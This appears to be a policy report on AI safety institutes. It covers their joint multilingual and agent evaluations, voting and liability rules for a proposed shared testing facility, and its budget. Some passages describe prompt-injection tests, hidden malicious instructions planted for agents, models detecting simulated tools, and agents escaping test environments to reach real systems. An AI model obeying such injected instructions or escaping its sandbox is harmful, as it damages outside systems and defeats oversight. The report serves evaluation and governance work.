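A national institute was quicker to set up. Britain already had a team in place, and ministers told it to have its evaluations ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. The AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing after almost eight months of operation, including its time as the taskforce. The founders of a pooled facility would first have had to negotiate its terms and define its purpose, when hardly anyone had done this kind of work. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, who were running the British institute a year later, recalled that there had been "no playbook" for it.

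But speed mostly explains why the first institute was national. Once Britain had a working team, Japan or Canada could probably have got tests sooner by sending it money and staff than by hiring their own team. The year between the Bletchley and San Francisco meetings was long enough to start talks about sharing the British institute, but no government seems to have suggested it. Dowden's "international offer" might have grown into a shared institute, but in practice Britain offered to help other countries build their own testing capacity.

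The reason ministers gave most directly was the need for secret knowledge. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government said that only governments could run national security evaluations, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. Dowden had told the UN much the same, and pointed out that the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was advising the taskforce. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 commentary from the think tank CEPA, still said that institutes have access to national security information that AI companies lack.

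Suppose a model gives advice about how to make a pathogen spread more easily. To judge whether the advice would work, testers may need information that governments keep secret from attackers. A British tester with security clearance can ask a colleague in the defence ministry. A tester at an international facility may not be allowed to ask, and the ministry may not want a record of the question kept at a facility shared by ten states.

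That is a real obstacle to pooling the most sensitive tests, but ministers were explaining why governments had to test models and could not leave it to companies. They did not say that one government could never share such work with another. Much of the British institute's programme needed little or no secret knowledge. Two of its four priorities were the effect of AI on society, including bias and psychological harm, and whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. A pooled facility could have taken on that work and left the tests that needed secrets to national teams.

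Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models by June 2023, five months before the British institute opened. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits these promises with giving the British effort much of its early momentum. At Bletchley Park, companies agreed to "deepen access", according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. An international facility would have started without any of these commitments.

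The promises were not firmly tied to one institution, though. The companies had made them to the taskforce, and the UK government said it would still have to seek the same access for the institute. A company willing to transfer its promise from one British body to another might also have extended it to a joint facility that included Britain, although it would have had more reason to worry about leaks. There is no sign that anyone asked companies to do this. The promises to Britain also cannot explain why governments that had received none built institutes too.

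The wish for **control over policy** fits more of the evidence, partly because it applies to every country that built an institute. The leaders at Bletchley Park said that each government was responsible for the rules on AI in its own country, and they treated testing as part of that responsibility. Their plans for regulation also differed. The EU was about to pass a law, President Biden had just signed an executive order, and the British government had no AI bill planned for the next session of Parliament. Sunak told reporters that Britain needed to understand what models could do before it regulated them. All three needed experts who would answer their own policymakers' questions first, and a jointly run facility might have taken months to vote on whether to take up those questions.

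Prestige also mattered. Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety, and the United States did not want to follow a junior partner in a field where American companies led. Dowden said that every nation would want to protect its own interests and strategic advantage, though he argued that the most important steps would be international.

A joint testing facility would not have taken any decisions away from governments, which weakens this explanation. Even the British institute had no power to regulate, and ministers were free to ignore its findings. Governments that pooled their testing would have given up a lesser power, that of choosing which model to test next and hearing the result before anyone else. That may have been enough to deter them, but no minister said so.

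**A network was easier to set up.** A statement of intent needs no treaty, no headquarters and no formula for sharing costs. Governments could go from Bletchley Park to a working network in a year because each one agreed to very little, though each still had to pay for its own testers. None of them published an estimate of the money or time a treaty organisation would have required, so this reason is inferred from what they did. It is a good explanation of why they linked their institutes loosely but a poor one of why they founded them, since Britain and the United States had theirs before the Network existed.

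## What have joint tests by national institutes shown?

Members of the International Network have published three joint tests of AI models, the closest anyone has come to a trial of shared testing. In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model and got scores as much as nine percentage points apart. They traced the difference on one test to mismatched settings, which they soon fixed, and on another to a real difference in approach. In the later exercises, one or two institutes led the work on each subject while the others mostly translated, checked and analysed, which amounted to something like pooled testing on a small scale. However, the members mostly tested models that anyone can download, and no member promised to rely on the results.

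### The three exercises

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Lead institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); United Kingdom (cyber) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two others for cyber |
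| Languages | Fourteen, on one of three tests | Ten | Nine |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards; hacking tasks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One AI judge and human reviewers | Two AI judges and human reviewers; for hacking, whether the model found a hidden string |

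The American, British and Singaporean teams ran the pilot in October and November 2024 and met every week. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they used well-known public tests, even though at least two were probably too easy to tell good models apart. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent on the maths test, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and different rules for picking out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

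That left the British team's result 1.6 points behind the American team's, slightly more than the margins of error the two teams had stated. The American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples, but the British team had not, which may explain some of the difference.

The language exercise was much larger. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore tested them on two open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, though every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

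Some gaps between languages were much wider. The Japanese team tested prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text meant to override a model's original instructions. Against one model, the attacks succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A country that relied on English tests alone would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable that model was in Japanese.

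The British institute led a separate strand of cyber tests. These included 800 attempts at an existing set of hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and 130,000 samples from a test that France had developed for its own use.

In the agent exercise, members gave models software tools and tasks to carry out. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but led the model to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the stronger model passed about 46 per cent of the time and the weaker one about 23 per cent.

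A model could fail a task by refusing a harmless request or using a tool badly, so these figures do not mean that the models behaved dangerously in more than half of the tasks. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The tools were simulated, and both models occasionally seemed to detect this. In one case, a model created a false identity as asked and added a reminder to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

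The British, Australian and EU teams ran the hacking tasks on two open-weight models. In one set of runs the better model solved 67.5 per cent of the easier tasks but only 10.5 per cent of the harder ones. The United States did not take part, although the teams used software that its institute had written. Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders of the exercise, while *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists Japan.

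### How two teams get different scores from one model

When two institutes test how well a model can hack into practice systems, one may have an older version of the model, or a copy compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

Next, the testers write the prompt. In the pilot's reading test, the American team told the model to reason step by step and gave it detailed instructions refined for that test. The British team gave it basic instructions and no worked examples. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The teams had varied their prompts on purpose to see how much the differences mattered. Institutes that have not agreed on what to measure can publish different scores that are both correct. A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do should prompt it as the Americans did, while one who wants to know how it serves ordinary users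 might prefer the British approach.

The teams also choose how much randomness to allow in a model's output. A language model writes by picking one word, or part of a word, at a time from options with different odds. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In the agent exercise, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier hacking tasks by about 39 per cent. The other model's score hardly changed, possibly because a second setting limited it to the 64 most likely options for each pick. Two teams that report the same temperature may therefore still have tested under different conditions.

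Agents also need tools, time and computing power, but Seah and colleagues found that scores depended on these less than they expected. Removing a tool lowered scores slightly, because the models found workarounds, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could process hardly helped. The two models tested failed most of the harder tasks, so a stronger one might benefit more from a higher limit.

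The choice of test made the biggest difference, so two institutes with identical settings could reach opposite conclusions by picking different tasks.

Faults in a test can look like weakness in the model. One hacking task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but a team that did not read the records could have reported the models as safer than they were.

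Because human scoring is slow, the institutes had another AI model judge each answer against written criteria. In the language exercise, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. The agent exercise used two judges, and disagreement with human reviewers ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for one and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language.

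A judge that rarely disagrees with humans can still miss many unacceptable answers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge and the humans disagreed about the acceptability of only 40, but those 40 were about half of the 81 answers that the humans had found unacceptable. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, a pattern that Vij and colleagues found in several languages.

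Human reviewers disagree too, sometimes for good reasons. Canada's reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to get the model to break the law was a legal request there. A shared laboratory would face the same problem and would need either one rule for all its members or a separate score for each.

The teams also decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would score 20 per cent on average, but about 89 per cent if one success in ten attempts is enough. In the agent exercise, a model solved roughly half of the easier hacking tasks on some attempts but not others, so the counting method could change the result a great deal.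 Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

### What the institutes changed

After the pilot, the teams agreed on their prompts for the cyber tests in advance and used the same British software to run the tests and read the results. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that this made reviews faster and comparisons more reliable.

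The language exercise led to further changes. The Japanese team pointed out that reviewers could see the judge's verdict and which model had written each answer, either of which could have influenced them. In the agent exercise, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main review sheet. It also used two judges instead of one, and reviewers recorded whether an answer made sense as well as whether it was safe.

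The institutes were slower to stop relying on single test runs. After an exercise with only one run per language, Vij and colleagues recommended repeating tests in every language. The fraud and leak tests in the agent exercise again used a single run for each model and language. With only 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks, which could easily be chance.

The way the members divided the work also limits what they learned. Singapore ran the main language tests itself in both later exercises, although Japan and Australia repeated some of them in the language exercise to check whether the computing environment mattered. In the agent exercise's cyber strand, three teams started from the same set-up, then each varied different settings. This is an efficient way to study methods, but it gives little evidence of whether separate teams would now get similar results.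 The pilot is still the clearest comparison of several institutes' scores on the same test, and it covered only school maths and reading comprehension.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each of the ten members had done in each exercise. They distinguished design authority (control over what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, money and access to models that a test needs).

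The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom did both in all three exercises. Australia ran models in the two later exercises without leading either, and France, South Korea and the EU each did so once. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs.

Kenya's role in designing the tests grew from the language exercise to the agent exercise. In the first, its staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the second, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with the software tools to go with them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, with its own scoring instructions. Adan and colleagues call Kenya's role "content authority" because it supplied material within rules that others had set.

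The division of work mattered for the results because the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could spot the judges' mistakes in Kiswahili but had no documented way to change the judges and rerun the test. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the mistakes.

This evidence has limits. It comes mainly from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a member may have run models without anyone recording it. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles. Canada is rich and its role looked much like Kenya's, so money alone does not explain who ran the models. An institute also does not need to do everything with its own staff. For the language exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, according to the Australian Department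 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

Paying for a test and suggesting questions would therefore not give a member of a pooled facility much control over the result. The facility would run the models itself, so most members would start out in a position like Kenya's. Unlike Kenya, they would jointly own the computers, so no lead institute could withdraw them. But if a member was regularly outvoted, others might still decide what counted as fraud in its language.

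Adan and colleagues suggest conditions for joint tests that would also work for a shared facility. Each participant would lead at least one group of tasks, including their scoring. It would have direct access to models and computing power, on written terms lasting several years. It could publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools it helped build.

Direct access is the hardest of these to reconcile with pooling, because if every member could run a developer's unreleased model, the developer would again have to deal with ten sets of testers. As a compromise, members could send staff to the facility or order a repeat test there, but not take a copy of the model away. This would give them some control over how the test is run without multiplying the risk of a leak.

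### What the members have agreed since

By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise later than the one in July 2025. The members had shifted from running exercises to writing guidance.

At their meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the national institutes went beyond the basic points on objectives and quality checks. According to UK AISI, they agreed that evaluators should describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat a test, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They also agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, because their own joint exercises had shown the need for this.

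The institutes did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. The template matters because a government can't easily rely on another's result if the report leaves out the temperature setting, the number of attempts or the scoring rules. They also left open how much testers should share about dangerous abilities, what to test first when money is short, and how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

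They finished their first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for independent testers who assess models for governments and businesses, and it covers automated evaluations, which score answers without direct human judgement. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its four parts:

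1. Decide what the evaluation is for and choose suitable tests.
2. Make results comparable by attending to the model's settings and the scoring criteria.
3. Improve the prompts and tools in stages until they draw out the performance that matters for the purpose.
4. Keep proper records, and look for faults.

Each part of the document deals with something that went wrong, or could have, in the joint exercises. With it, the three pilot teams might have matched their answer limits and scoring rules at the start instead of tracing the mismatch afterwards. They could not have used it to decide whether the American or the British prompt was right for the reading test, because that depends on the test's purpose.

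Members had already run an exercise on agents but left guidance on them for later. Individual institutes have published their own views on some of the questions left open in San Diego, but these do not commit the other members. The Canadian institute argued in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result, but withhold sensitive material such as test questions about biological weapons. The French institute advised testers with little money to start by asking which decision their results would inform.

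### Is a network enough?

A network seems to be enough for institutes to agree on methods. Three institutes found the cause of a six-point gap by sharing code and reading the model's answers, without a joint budget or a new building. Through the Network, they also found reviewers for languages that none of the three could have covered alone.

The exercises weaken one argument for a new laboratory, because they show that one willing institute can run tests for everyone if the models are free to download and the tests are public. Singapore tested models in ten languages for the whole group, on its own platform and without a treaty.

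The members have hardly tried the harder cases together, which are the ones a pooled facility would be for. These exercises used open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's permission, so they show almost nothing about whether ten governments could get a company's unreleased model. A leaked maths test also matters much less than a leaked method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody had to rely on the scores, so the members didn't have to decide what to do if they disagreed with them.

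The American and British institutes came closer to those conditions in late 2024. Together they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and they published joint reports in November and December. So two governments could work together on an unreleased model without founding an institution. But these two had the best access to American companies, so the same approach may not work for a country such as Kenya.

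A network of volunteers also has trouble keeping up with new model releases. The members published three exercises within nine months and then apparently none for more than a year. The United States, home to most frontier developers, had already dropped out of the third. A facility with its own staff and a fixed programme could test each important model as it appeared, provided that developers gave it access and members kept paying. A small permanent team within the Network could provide some of the same benefit for less money, but members have not tried funding one.

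## Who would control the facility?

A council of member states would probably control the facility, as happens at CERN and other shared laboratories. The country with the most frontier developers would probably pay the most, and would also have the most to lose from a bad result. If votes were proportional to payments, that country could block a test of its own companies' models, alone or with one ally. If every country had one vote, the others could overrule it, but it might refuse to join. One compromise is to weight votes by payment only on the budget, and to leave individual tests to a director who takes no orders from governments. It is much less clear who would compensate an outsider harmed by a test.

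### How three shared laboratories take decisions

CERN has its particle accelerators near Geneva. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which ten countries agreed to found in the early 1970s, has its headquarters in Heidelberg. ITER, which is building a fusion reactor in the south of France, is the only one of the three to which both the United States and China belong. Its other five members are the EU (through its atomic energy community, Euratom), India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

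The table gives the main rules of CERN, EMBL and ITER, taken from the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (CERN, 1953), the *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (EMBL, 2012) and the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006).

| | CERN | EMBL | ITER |
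|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Up to two delegates per member | Up to two delegates per member | Up to four representatives per member |
| Ordinary decisions | One vote each, simple majority | One vote each, simple majority | Consensus; failing that, votes weighted by contribution |
| Budget | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting, who must also pay two-thirds of contributions or include all but one of the voters | Unanimity for the total; consensus or a weighted vote for each year |
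| Changes to the programme | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity of those voting | Consensus or a weighted vote each year |
| Director-general | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity |
| New members | Unanimity | Open to members of a parent body | Unanimity |
| Leaving | After the convention's first seven years | After the agreement's first six years | After the agreement's first ten years; never for the host |
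| Removing a member | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members | No rule |

CERN's council appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority of all members, but approves the budget by two-thirds of those voting, which is easier to reach when some members abstain. If a council of ten used these rules and four members abstained, a candidate for director-general would still need seven votes, while the budget would need only four.

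EMBL takes account of how much each member pays only in votes on the annual budget and on whether to end or limit the agreement after its first seven years. Large contributors therefore have extra protection on financial matters but no extra say over the science. ITER weights its members' votes on a wider range of subjects, though many of the most important decisions require unanimity.

### Why members would disagree more than physicists do

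When an international physics laboratory discovers a particle, all its member countries benefit. They may disagree over costs and contracts, but none of their companies will lose customers because of the discovery.

A test result can seriously harm one member's interests and help another's. If the facility finds that a model from country A meaningfully helps with cyberattacks, its developer may lose sales to a rival in country B. Country A's delegate then has a reason to attack the test method, and country B's delegate has a reason to defend it, whatever either thinks of the evidence.

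ITER, the international fusion project, is good evidence that rivals can run a laboratory together. Representatives of the United States, China and Russia were still meeting on its council in November 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *Governance*. But ITER's members have agreed to share the scientific benefits equally, and none of them is selling fusion power yet, so the project is weak evidence that rivals would publish findings about each other's products.

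### A vote on one company's model

In this invented example, ten countries run a testing facility. Country A is home to most frontier developers and pays 40 per cent of the budget. B pays 12 per cent, J pays 3 per cent, and the other seven pay the remaining 45. The director asks the council to approve a test of a new model from one of A's companies, and A objects.

One of the voting rules below comes from Fusion for Energy (2009), an EU agency that supplies parts for ITER. It put its members into bands, with five votes each for Euratom, France, Germany, Italy and the UK, and one, two or three for each of the others. In the example, country A has five votes, B and one other country have three each, five countries have two each, and J and one other have one each.

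| Voting rule | Only A objects | A and J object | A and B object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; two-thirds needed | 9 to 1: test goes ahead | 8 to 2: goes ahead | 8 to 2: goes ahead |
| Votes weighted by payment; simple majority | 60 to 40: goes ahead | 57 to 43: goes ahead | 48 to 52: blocked |
| Votes weighted by payment; two-thirds needed | 60 to 40: blocked | 57 to 43: blocked | 48 to 52: blocked |
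| EMBL's budget rule | 9 states paying 60%: goes ahead | 8 states paying 57%: blocked | 8 states paying 48%: blocked |
| Banded votes; two-thirds needed | 18 to 5: goes ahead | 17 to 6: goes ahead | 15 to 8: blocked |

Under EMBL's budget rule, A cannot block the test alone, because the other nine count as "all but one". It needs one other country, however small, to vote against the test. An abstention is not enough, because abstentions do not count under EMBL's *Rules of Procedure for the Council of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2017). If J abstained, eight of the nine voters would be in favour and the test would go ahead. Still, a small country may vote with A because it cares more about A's goodwill than about one test.

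Weighted votes could also let A and B impose decisions on everyone else. With 52 per cent of the votes between them, they could drop a type of test that their companies do badly on. A cap on contributions would help. If A paid only 30 per cent, the other nine members would have 70 per cent of the votes and could overrule A even on decisions that need a two-thirds majority.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), the Centre for Future Generations' plan for building AI jointly, suggests weighting votes partly by investment and requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions. That is reasonable when members are paying for a product they will share, but in a testing facility it would give the most votes to the country whose companies faced the most tests.

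The formal count understates A's power, because A could also stop paying. Under CERN's rules, a member loses its vote only when it owes more than its combined contributions for the current and previous years. By then, the facility in the example would have gone a long time without 40 per cent of its income.

One vote per state is therefore the better rule for decisions about testing, as long as the largest payer also has some financial protection, which EMBL's budget rule offers. The other states could not easily double the largest payer's bill, and that state could not use its contribution to choose the tests.

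### Four decisions the council would face

Having the council vote separately on each model to be tested would be slow, and every vote would be a dispute about a particular company. EMBL's council normally meets twice a year. Members can decide by letter between meetings, but they must normally be given at least two months to reply, or one month in an emergency, and a single objection stops the decision. At CERN, the council's president or five members can call an extra meeting in exceptional circumstances (CERN, 2023), which would help in a crisis but not with routine work.

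The council could agree on a general rule, such as testing every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and let the director apply it. A member that objected would then have to argue against a rule that covered every country's companies. CERN lets members choose which programmes to join, and they pay only for those and usually vote only on those. A testing facility could offer its biological tests as a separate programme for countries with suitable experts, while all members took part in the rest.

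Deciding what counts as a dangerous result is harder. The councils of CERN and EMBL do not have to vote on what an experiment has found, and a testing facility's scientists could likewise report without a vote that a model broke into seven of ten practice networks. But someone would still have to decide whether that result is dangerous.

Neither CERN's convention nor EMBL's agreement mentions danger thresholds, so if the facility copied their default rules, a simple majority could change a threshold at any meeting. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into six or more networks in a test. If one country's model broke into seven, that country could persuade enough other members to raise the threshold to eight. To prevent this, the founders could require two-thirds of all members to approve a change, and apply each change only to models that developers submit afterwards.

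Scientists could propose the thresholds. Members of EMBL's Scientific Advisory Committee serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, though they can only advise. Petropoulos and colleagues also want their institution to decide in advance which AI capabilities would trigger stricter oversight, so that its leaders would not have to invent rules under pressure.

Control over publication depends heavily on what happens if the council does nothing. CERN and EMBL must make their results available, while ITER may wait a reasonable time to protect inventions. If publishing a testing facility's report required a two-thirds vote weighted by payment, member A could keep any report secret by itself. If reports came out after 30 days unless two-thirds of all members voted for a delay, A would need six other members to vote with it.

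Any two members of EMBL's council can demand a secret ballot. Under a similar rule at the facility, a small country that depended on A for trade or defence might vote more honestly, but the public would not learn which governments had tried to hold back a warning. EMBL's council also keeps its minutes confidential unless it decides otherwise.

Admission would be simplest among countries that already work together. Any member of the European Molecular Biology Conference, an older body to which all EMBL's founders belonged, may join EMBL. Membership in the International Network could likewise qualify a country to join a testing facility, although China is not a member. If admission required a unanimous vote, as it does at CERN and ITER, one founder could exclude a rival indefinitely.

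Petropoulos and colleagues propose two levels of membership. Full members would vote and see the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and see only lower-security projects. The first full members would be European countries and close partners such as Canada. The proposal does not name the United States among them. For a testing facility, two levels would reduce leaks, but partial members would have to rely on tests they could not inspect.

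The council also needs a way to remove a member. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. ITER's founders did not include a way to expel members, and Russia kept its seat there.

A testing facility would sometimes have to act quickly, because a member that leaked secret test questions could spoil a test within days. The director could cut off that member's access at once and ask the council to confirm the decision later. A member that left voluntarily would still know what it had learned there. Under the ITER agreement, withdrawal does not cancel obligations a member has already taken on, and a similar clause could bind former members to secrecy.

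### The director, the staff and the developers

Petropoulos and colleagues argue that a board of openly political representatives is better than one that looks neutral but encourages covert influence. They would limit those politicians to strategy and leave daily decisions to the institution's leaders. Under this arrangement, governments could help write a testing facility's rules but could not edit its report on a particular model.

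The director would depend on member governments for the job. ITER's council appoints its director-general for five years by unanimous vote and can extend the term once by the same vote. Under these rules, a director who published a damaging report in the fourth year about a model from one member country would need that country's vote to stay. A single, longer term would remove that pressure, and appointment by two-thirds of all members would prevent one country from vetoing every strict candidate.

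All three laboratories forbid their staff to take instructions from any government. This rule is easier to enforce for permanent staff than for seconded staff, whose employers lend them for a few years. ITER lets its members second staff, and the facility would probably need to do the same because national institutes employ many of the experienced testers, but testers who expect to return to a ministry may not want to embarrass it.

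The facility could bar testers from evaluating models made in their own country. But A would probably supply many of the best testers as well as most of the models, so a strict rule would keep skilled people off the most important work. Mixed teams may be more practical, with at least one tester from outside the model's home country checking every score. If the facility followed ITER in considering contributions when it allocates posts, the problem would be worse, because A could claim roughly 40 per cent of them.

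Engineers on loan from developers would have a more serious conflict of interest. They could install a model and explain its unusual features, but they should not choose the tests or score the answers. Frazier warns that regulators and the public may doubt even sound research if they learn that the researcher has ties to industry.

Gifts from developers carry a similar risk. Frazier warned that private donors to a Californian plan for public computing power could have attached conditions that steered the research. EMBL accepts private gifts only if two-thirds of the members voting agree, whereas CERN's council can leave the decision to a director-general. EMBL's rule suits a testing facility better, especially if it also covers free computing time from a company whose models are due for testing.

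Developers could still advise the council on technical matters, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest for the institution they propose, without having a vote. The facility could also have an independent assessor like ITER's, who examines its management every two years, has full access to staff and records, and reports only to the council. The assessor could check whether the facility had treated some companies more leniently than others.

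### What the host state could do

A host state has power beyond what the voting rules give it. It supplies the site, decides who may enter the country and enforces its own laws. CERN's members agree to help people and information move between them, but they keep their immigration laws and may withhold information for security reasons. The host of a testing facility could refuse a visa to another member's tester unless its agreement with the facility provided otherwise.

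ITER must obey French law on safety, licensing and protection from malicious acts, despite its legal immunities. Council decisions in these areas also need the consent of Euratom, which is formally the host party. These rules are sensible for a nuclear reactor, but at an AI facility a similar clause could let the host stop a cyber test that every other member had approved, perhaps because the test might break the host's computer misuse law.

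If A hosted the facility, its companies' models would not have to leave the country, which might make the companies less worried about theft. But A would pay the most, be home to most of the developers and have legal authority over the site. A host without a frontier developer would have less of a stake in the results, though it would have to protect some of the most valuable software in the world.

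Founders can bargain over the site. Japan had also wanted to host ITER, and according to the European Commission, Euratom agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, pass on to Japan supply work worth about 10 per cent of construction costs, and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution warranted. A similar deal might persuade A to accept a site abroad, but giving A the directorship would defeat much of the purpose of putting the facility there.

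ITER's host is the only member that may never withdraw. A testing facility should have the same rule, because a departing host would still have the building, the computers and perhaps the secret test questions on its territory. The founders could set other limits on the host in its agreement with the facility. At EMBL, such an agreement needs the approval of two-thirds of all members.

### Who would compensate an injured outsider?

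In 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems outside the tests, including in UK AI Security Institute runs reported in August. A pooled facility would test agents regularly, so its founders should prepare for the same thing to happen there.

Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital's appointment system in a member state, costing the hospital €2 million. The hospital might try to sue the facility in a national court, but international organisations usually have immunity from such courts, partly so that no member can use its judges to control them. The hospital could therefore be worse off than if a national institute had caused the damage, in which case it could usually sue that institute's government, within limits.

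Of the three founding agreements, only ITER's has an article on liability. ITER must compensate outsiders for damage it is legally liable for, but this obligation does not waive its immunity. The council can waive immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation or its members. Both the waiver and the details of compensation need a unanimous vote, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. At a testing facility, a member could block either one if it feared that a payment would make its company's model look dangerous.

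ITER pays compensation from its yearly operating budget and any insurance. If these are not enough, its members must discuss raising the overall budget, which again requires unanimity. Members are not liable merely because they belong to ITER. Under such rules, a hospital with a small claim might be paid quickly, but the victims of a major accident would depend on every government agreeing to provide more money.

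ITER's agreement gives it immunity in its members' territory, so a hospital in a non-member country might find a court there willing to hear a case against a similar body. The hospital could still struggle to collect any damages if the facility's bank accounts and buildings were all in member states.

The facility and the developer might also blame each other. The facility could argue that the model behaved in a way nobody had warned it about, and the developer could reply that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. Their contract could divide the cost between them, but the hospital should not have to wait while they argue.

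It would be better if the founding treaty required the facility to pay claims first and recover the developer's share later. Outsiders could take their claims to an independent arbitrator without having to prove negligence. The facility could set money aside before testing began, much as ITER must build up a fund during its operation to pay for dismantling the reactor.

Insurance could cover part of the cost, though insurers have little experience of such accidents to help them price it. They would at least have a reason to inspect the test environment. Frazier describes how American car insurers began developing crash tests after realising that safer cars would mean fewer claims.

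## What would it cost, and who would pay?

A pooled testing facility would probably cost about £100 million a year, close to what Britain may soon spend on its own institute. If members split the bill by national income, small countries could easily afford their shares, but the United States would owe more than half unless its share was capped. Equal shares would cost the United States less but would be too expensive for a country like Kenya. Developers could pay part of the cost, though letting them decide whether and how much to pay would be risky.

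### What the national institutes spend

In October 2025, DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, planned to give the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30 to continue its existing work. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million, which the chancellor then included in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this funding would cover. If ministers spread it over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year, giving the institute £100 million a year in total.

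The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects the center to eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the center would need.

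Obernolte's figure, about £75 million, is within the range of the British budgets. Both institutes also do research and standards work, so their budgets are only a rough guide to the cost of a laboratory that mainly tests models.

### A budget built from its parts

The estimate below is for a facility that tests 20 models a year. It uses assumed prices and the invented workload from the earlier example, in which a thorough pooled test took 200 staff-weeks and 800 hours of specialists' time.

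| Item | Assumption | £ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people at £200,000 each, including pensions and other employment costs | 40 |
| Running the tests | 20 models, 50 sets of tasks, five repeats, £2,000 a run | 10 |
| Own computing power | Rented chips for white-box tests and practice networks | 20 |
| Secure premises | Rent, guards, isolated networks and vetting | 12 |
| Outside specialists | 16,000 hours at £125 | 2 |
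| Laboratory studies | Two at £4 million | 8 |
| Insurance and reserve | Includes money for injured outsiders | 8 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

Twenty tests would take 4,000 staff-weeks, enough work for about 90 full-time testers. The other 110 people would build new tests, run the computers, protect the site and handle administration.

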